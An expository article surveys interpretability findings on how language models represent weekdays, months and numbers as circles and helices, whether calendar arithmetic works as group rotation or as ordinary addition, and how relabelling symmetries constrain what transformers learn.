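The cyclic group C₇ needs only seven points on the ring, one for each day of the week. If every angle between them also had a meaning, the relevant group would be the larger group of all rotations, and rotating halfway from one day to the next might mean moving forward twelve hours. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

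Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 2, they moved a weekday's activation at constant speed along a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it moved the activations in a late layer, close to the output.

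Clock times shifted the weekdays along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most. A move of the same length in a direction outside the ring's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. As prompts became less certain about which of two days was meant, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, and most stayed lined up with one of the two days instead of filling the gap between them.

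None of this rules out an action of C₇, which never uses the points between the days. But another result from the same study makes a simple rotation less plausible. In 16-word-piece excerpts from web text, the preceding words shifted all seven weekdays together, so the centre of the ring depended on the context. The positions of a given day varied by 0.65 ring radii, but by only 0.23 after Gupta and colleagues subtracted each context's own centre. Rotating by one day about a fixed centre would therefore miss the right point by about half a radius in a typical context, which is a large error because neighbouring days are only 0.9 radii apart. A single map for "one day later" would first have to correct for the context's shift.

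### Addition as rotation

Numbers offer a better-tested case, because a model can add many more pairs of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed linear map applied to nine quantities: a itself, and

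$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

They call this shape a generalised helix because it combines several circles with a line. Adding b should rotate the circle of period T by 360b/T degrees and move the point b steps along the line. For example, to add 37 and 45 on the circle of period 10, we add their angles, 252 and 180 degrees. The total of 432 degrees is the same direction as 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 82. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 162 degrees, which add up to 295.2 degrees, the position of 82.

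To test the helix model, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. This restored the right answer more effectively than the first nine principal components of the real activation did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes a + b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The researchers identify this process with the clock algorithm, but could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. They do not know whether the neurons use the angle-addition formulas for cosine and sine, and rotation might be only one of several methods the models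 use. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics in specific neurons.

The helix also has an end, so the shift by one acts regularly on only part of the number line. GPT-J's first principal component rises roughly linearly up to 99 and jumps at 100, which means the step from 99 to 100 has a different effect from the steps before it.

### Six months after August

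*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating its circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours the same way.

For each task, they located small subspaces of the activations that held the starting point, the number to add and the answer. In every task, the model combined the two inputs in the neurons of layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. It used the same layer for ordinary addition.

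They then copied activations between tasks. Copying the stored sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such transfers worked about as often as the model answered unaltered month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers even though both mean March. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied activation produced the right sum in 63% of cases, which suggests that many errors arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

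The condition T₁₂ = I fails at this layer because adding twelve changes the stored sum. The circles in layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only 2 divides 12. A circle of period 5 or 10 cannot represent the group of the months, since it puts the sums 3 and 15 at different angles. None of the periods divides 7, so none of the circles the model uses for weekdays can represent the group of the weekdays. At this stage the model adds whole numbers, and in later layers it converts the sum to an element of the smaller cyclic group. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does this conversion.

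In some cases the copied sum came out 100 too high, for example 114 instead of 14. A possible explanation is that the model does not represent the hundreds, since the sums in calendar questions are always small. The circles are consistent with this, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

Feucht and colleagues fitted circles to ordinary addition and then used them to set the sum in calendar questions. This moved the answer to the intended month, day or hour, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to these circles. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into sets that each have a single period, and the contributions of each set add up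 to a vector that points to the sum on its circle. Removing the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to answers that were off by one.

### Where the accounts disagree

The studies largely agree about features. Feucht and colleagues found the same circle that Engels and colleagues had found, at the position of the starting day or month. For the sums, they found circles with base-10 periods like those Kantamneni and Tegmark had found. Feucht and colleagues also cite several studies from 2024 to 2026 that found base-10 periods in number features.

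The disagreement is about the circuit that produces the answer. Engels and colleagues' suggestion implies that the model adds angles on the circle of weekdays. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined its inputs in layer 18. A late circle of answers, like the one in layer 25 of Mistral, could therefore result from the conversion from numbers. But Mistral may differ from Llama 3.1 8B, the only model Feucht and colleagues examined. They also did not test subtraction or questions about the interval between two months.

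There is less conflict between the two studies of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b explained Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and suspected that its gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, were the reason. Feucht and colleagues found that on calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number to add. These neurons can therefore form the kind of product that the formulas for adding angles require. For plain addition, however, both sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons.

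The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B computes with group actions is mixed. When it works out "three months later," it seems to move numbers around circles whose periods come from the decimal system, but it does not rotate the circle of months.

### Which other operations could act

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried the helix on other tasks in GPT-J. The table shows how much the right answer's logit rose, at the best layer, when they replaced the activation for a wrong number with three versions of the activation for the right one:

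| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

The helix does well on operations that suit its circles, whether or not they are reversible. Adding and subtracting rotate the circles, and the circle of period 2 directly gives the remainder modulo 2, even though taking that remainder is irreversible. The helix does badly on multiplying by 1.5, which is reversible but changes every angle by a different amount, and on rounding down, which ignores the circles' structure. The last row is an exception, because the helix does badly on solving x − a = 0 even though this only requires repeating a. GPT-J must therefore store some information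 about numbers outside the helix.

Word analogies are another candidate for a group action on concepts. Early word-embedding models such as Word2vec contain directions for some concepts, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Adding such a step v is a translation, and subtracting v undoes it. But repeating a nonzero translation never leads back to the starting point, so it cannot represent a cycle such as the months. If each month were the previous one plus v, a full year would add 12v, which would have to be zero. Exchanging "king" and "queen" also takes a reflection rather than a translation, because adding v to "queen" moves further from "king". The step from a country to its capital cannot be meaningfully repeated, since Paris has no capital. An analogy therefore tests a single map between two sets of words, but not how such maps compose.

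Negation looks more like a group action, since negating a statement twice should restore its truth value. It would act on activations as a matrix N with N² = I, which splits the space into directions that N preserves and directions that it reverses. Suppose the activation along one direction is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the activation along another is 1 for statements that contain "not" and −1 for those that don't. Negation flips the sign of both values, so their product stays the same.

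Testing whether negation acts as a reflection requires false statements as well as true ones. If true statements sit at +1 along the truth direction and false ones at −1, then reflecting a true statement and subtracting 2 from it give the same result. Negating a false statement has to raise the value by 2, which reflection does and subtraction does not. A direction that separates true statements from false ones therefore does not by itself show that negation acts as a two-element group. Two negations also don't always cancel in English, since "not unhappy" is weaker than "happy".

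Most relations can't be group actions because they aren't invertible. "Mother of" maps siblings to the same person, so it has no inverse, like resets and other irreversible operations. "Spouse of" defines an action of the two-element group, but only on married people who each have exactly one spouse.

### Relabelling the vocabulary

Group theory can still constrain a relation that has no inverse, if the group consists of relabellings that preserve the relation. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach. Its main example is a vocabulary of associated pairs. Swapping the two members of a pair, or exchanging whole pairs, does not change how likely any text is. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have equal length, each relabelling acts on them as an orthogonal matrix.

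This symmetry limits what the weights can learn:

1. Relabelling a text also relabels the model's prediction and the right answer, provided the weights already respect the symmetry. The loss stays the same.
2. Since the relabelled texts are equally likely, averaging over all texts gives a gradient that the relabelling leaves unchanged. As a matrix, the gradient commutes with every relabelling.
3. Two entries of such a matrix must be equal if some relabelling carries one pair of tokens to the other. There are only three kinds of ordered pair: a token with itself, with its partner, and with any other token.

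With 50 pairs of tokens, the 10,000 entries of a token-to-token matrix reduce to three numbers. Centring the embeddings removes the third, leaving αI + βC, where C swaps each token with its partner. This matrix multiplies the sum of two partners' vectors by α + β and their difference by α − β, as Schur's lemma requires. An attention head with such weights can attend only to the same token or its partner. A similar argument, based on random shifts in position, limits the other part of the weights to attending a fixed number of places back. Musat and colleagues prove that weights of this form keep it throughout training.

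In a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, 28 numbers describe all the allowed weights. Training mainly changed four of them. Three form an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The fourth corresponds to C and lets the network recall the memorised partner. When only these four could change, the network learned in much the same way.

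The method also covers relations that have no inverse. Suppose every mother in the vocabulary has two children. The relabellings that preserve "mother of" can swap families or siblings, and they sort ordered pairs of people into nine kinds, each with its own matrix. One of these matrices sends each child to its mother. It has no inverse and so is not in the group, but a network can learn it without breaking the symmetry because it commutes with the group. For "next month", the relabellings are the twelve shifts, and the allowed matrices are weighted sums of those shifts. "Three months later" is one of these matrices, but the theorem does not imply that training selects it.

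The result depends on strong idealisations. The theorem covers the average gradient over all possible texts, fixes the matrices that determine what each attention head writes, and treats the query and key weights as a single matrix. It also applies only to networks whose weights start in the allowed space, and randomly initialised weights do not start there. Musat and colleagues observed weights moving towards that space in experiments, but did not prove that they must.

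Two of the assumptions contradict each other, since nonzero vectors that are all orthogonal cannot add up to zero. The conflict is small for a large vocabulary, because the corners of a centred simplex do add up to zero, have the same permutation symmetries, and are nearly orthogonal. With 1,000 tokens, the cosine between any two corners is only −0.001. The extension to feed-forward layers is less well justified, because activation functions generally do not commute with the rotations that represent shifts in position.

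Ordinary vocabulary satisfies the main assumption least of all. The assumption requires every word pair to be interchangeable with every other, so that swapping "Alan" and "Turing" with "salt" and "pepper" throughout the training text would leave its statistics unchanged. But words differ in frequency and take part in many relations at once, and each additional relation leaves fewer ways to swap words while preserving them all. With fewer such swaps, the symmetry rules out less of what a network could learn.
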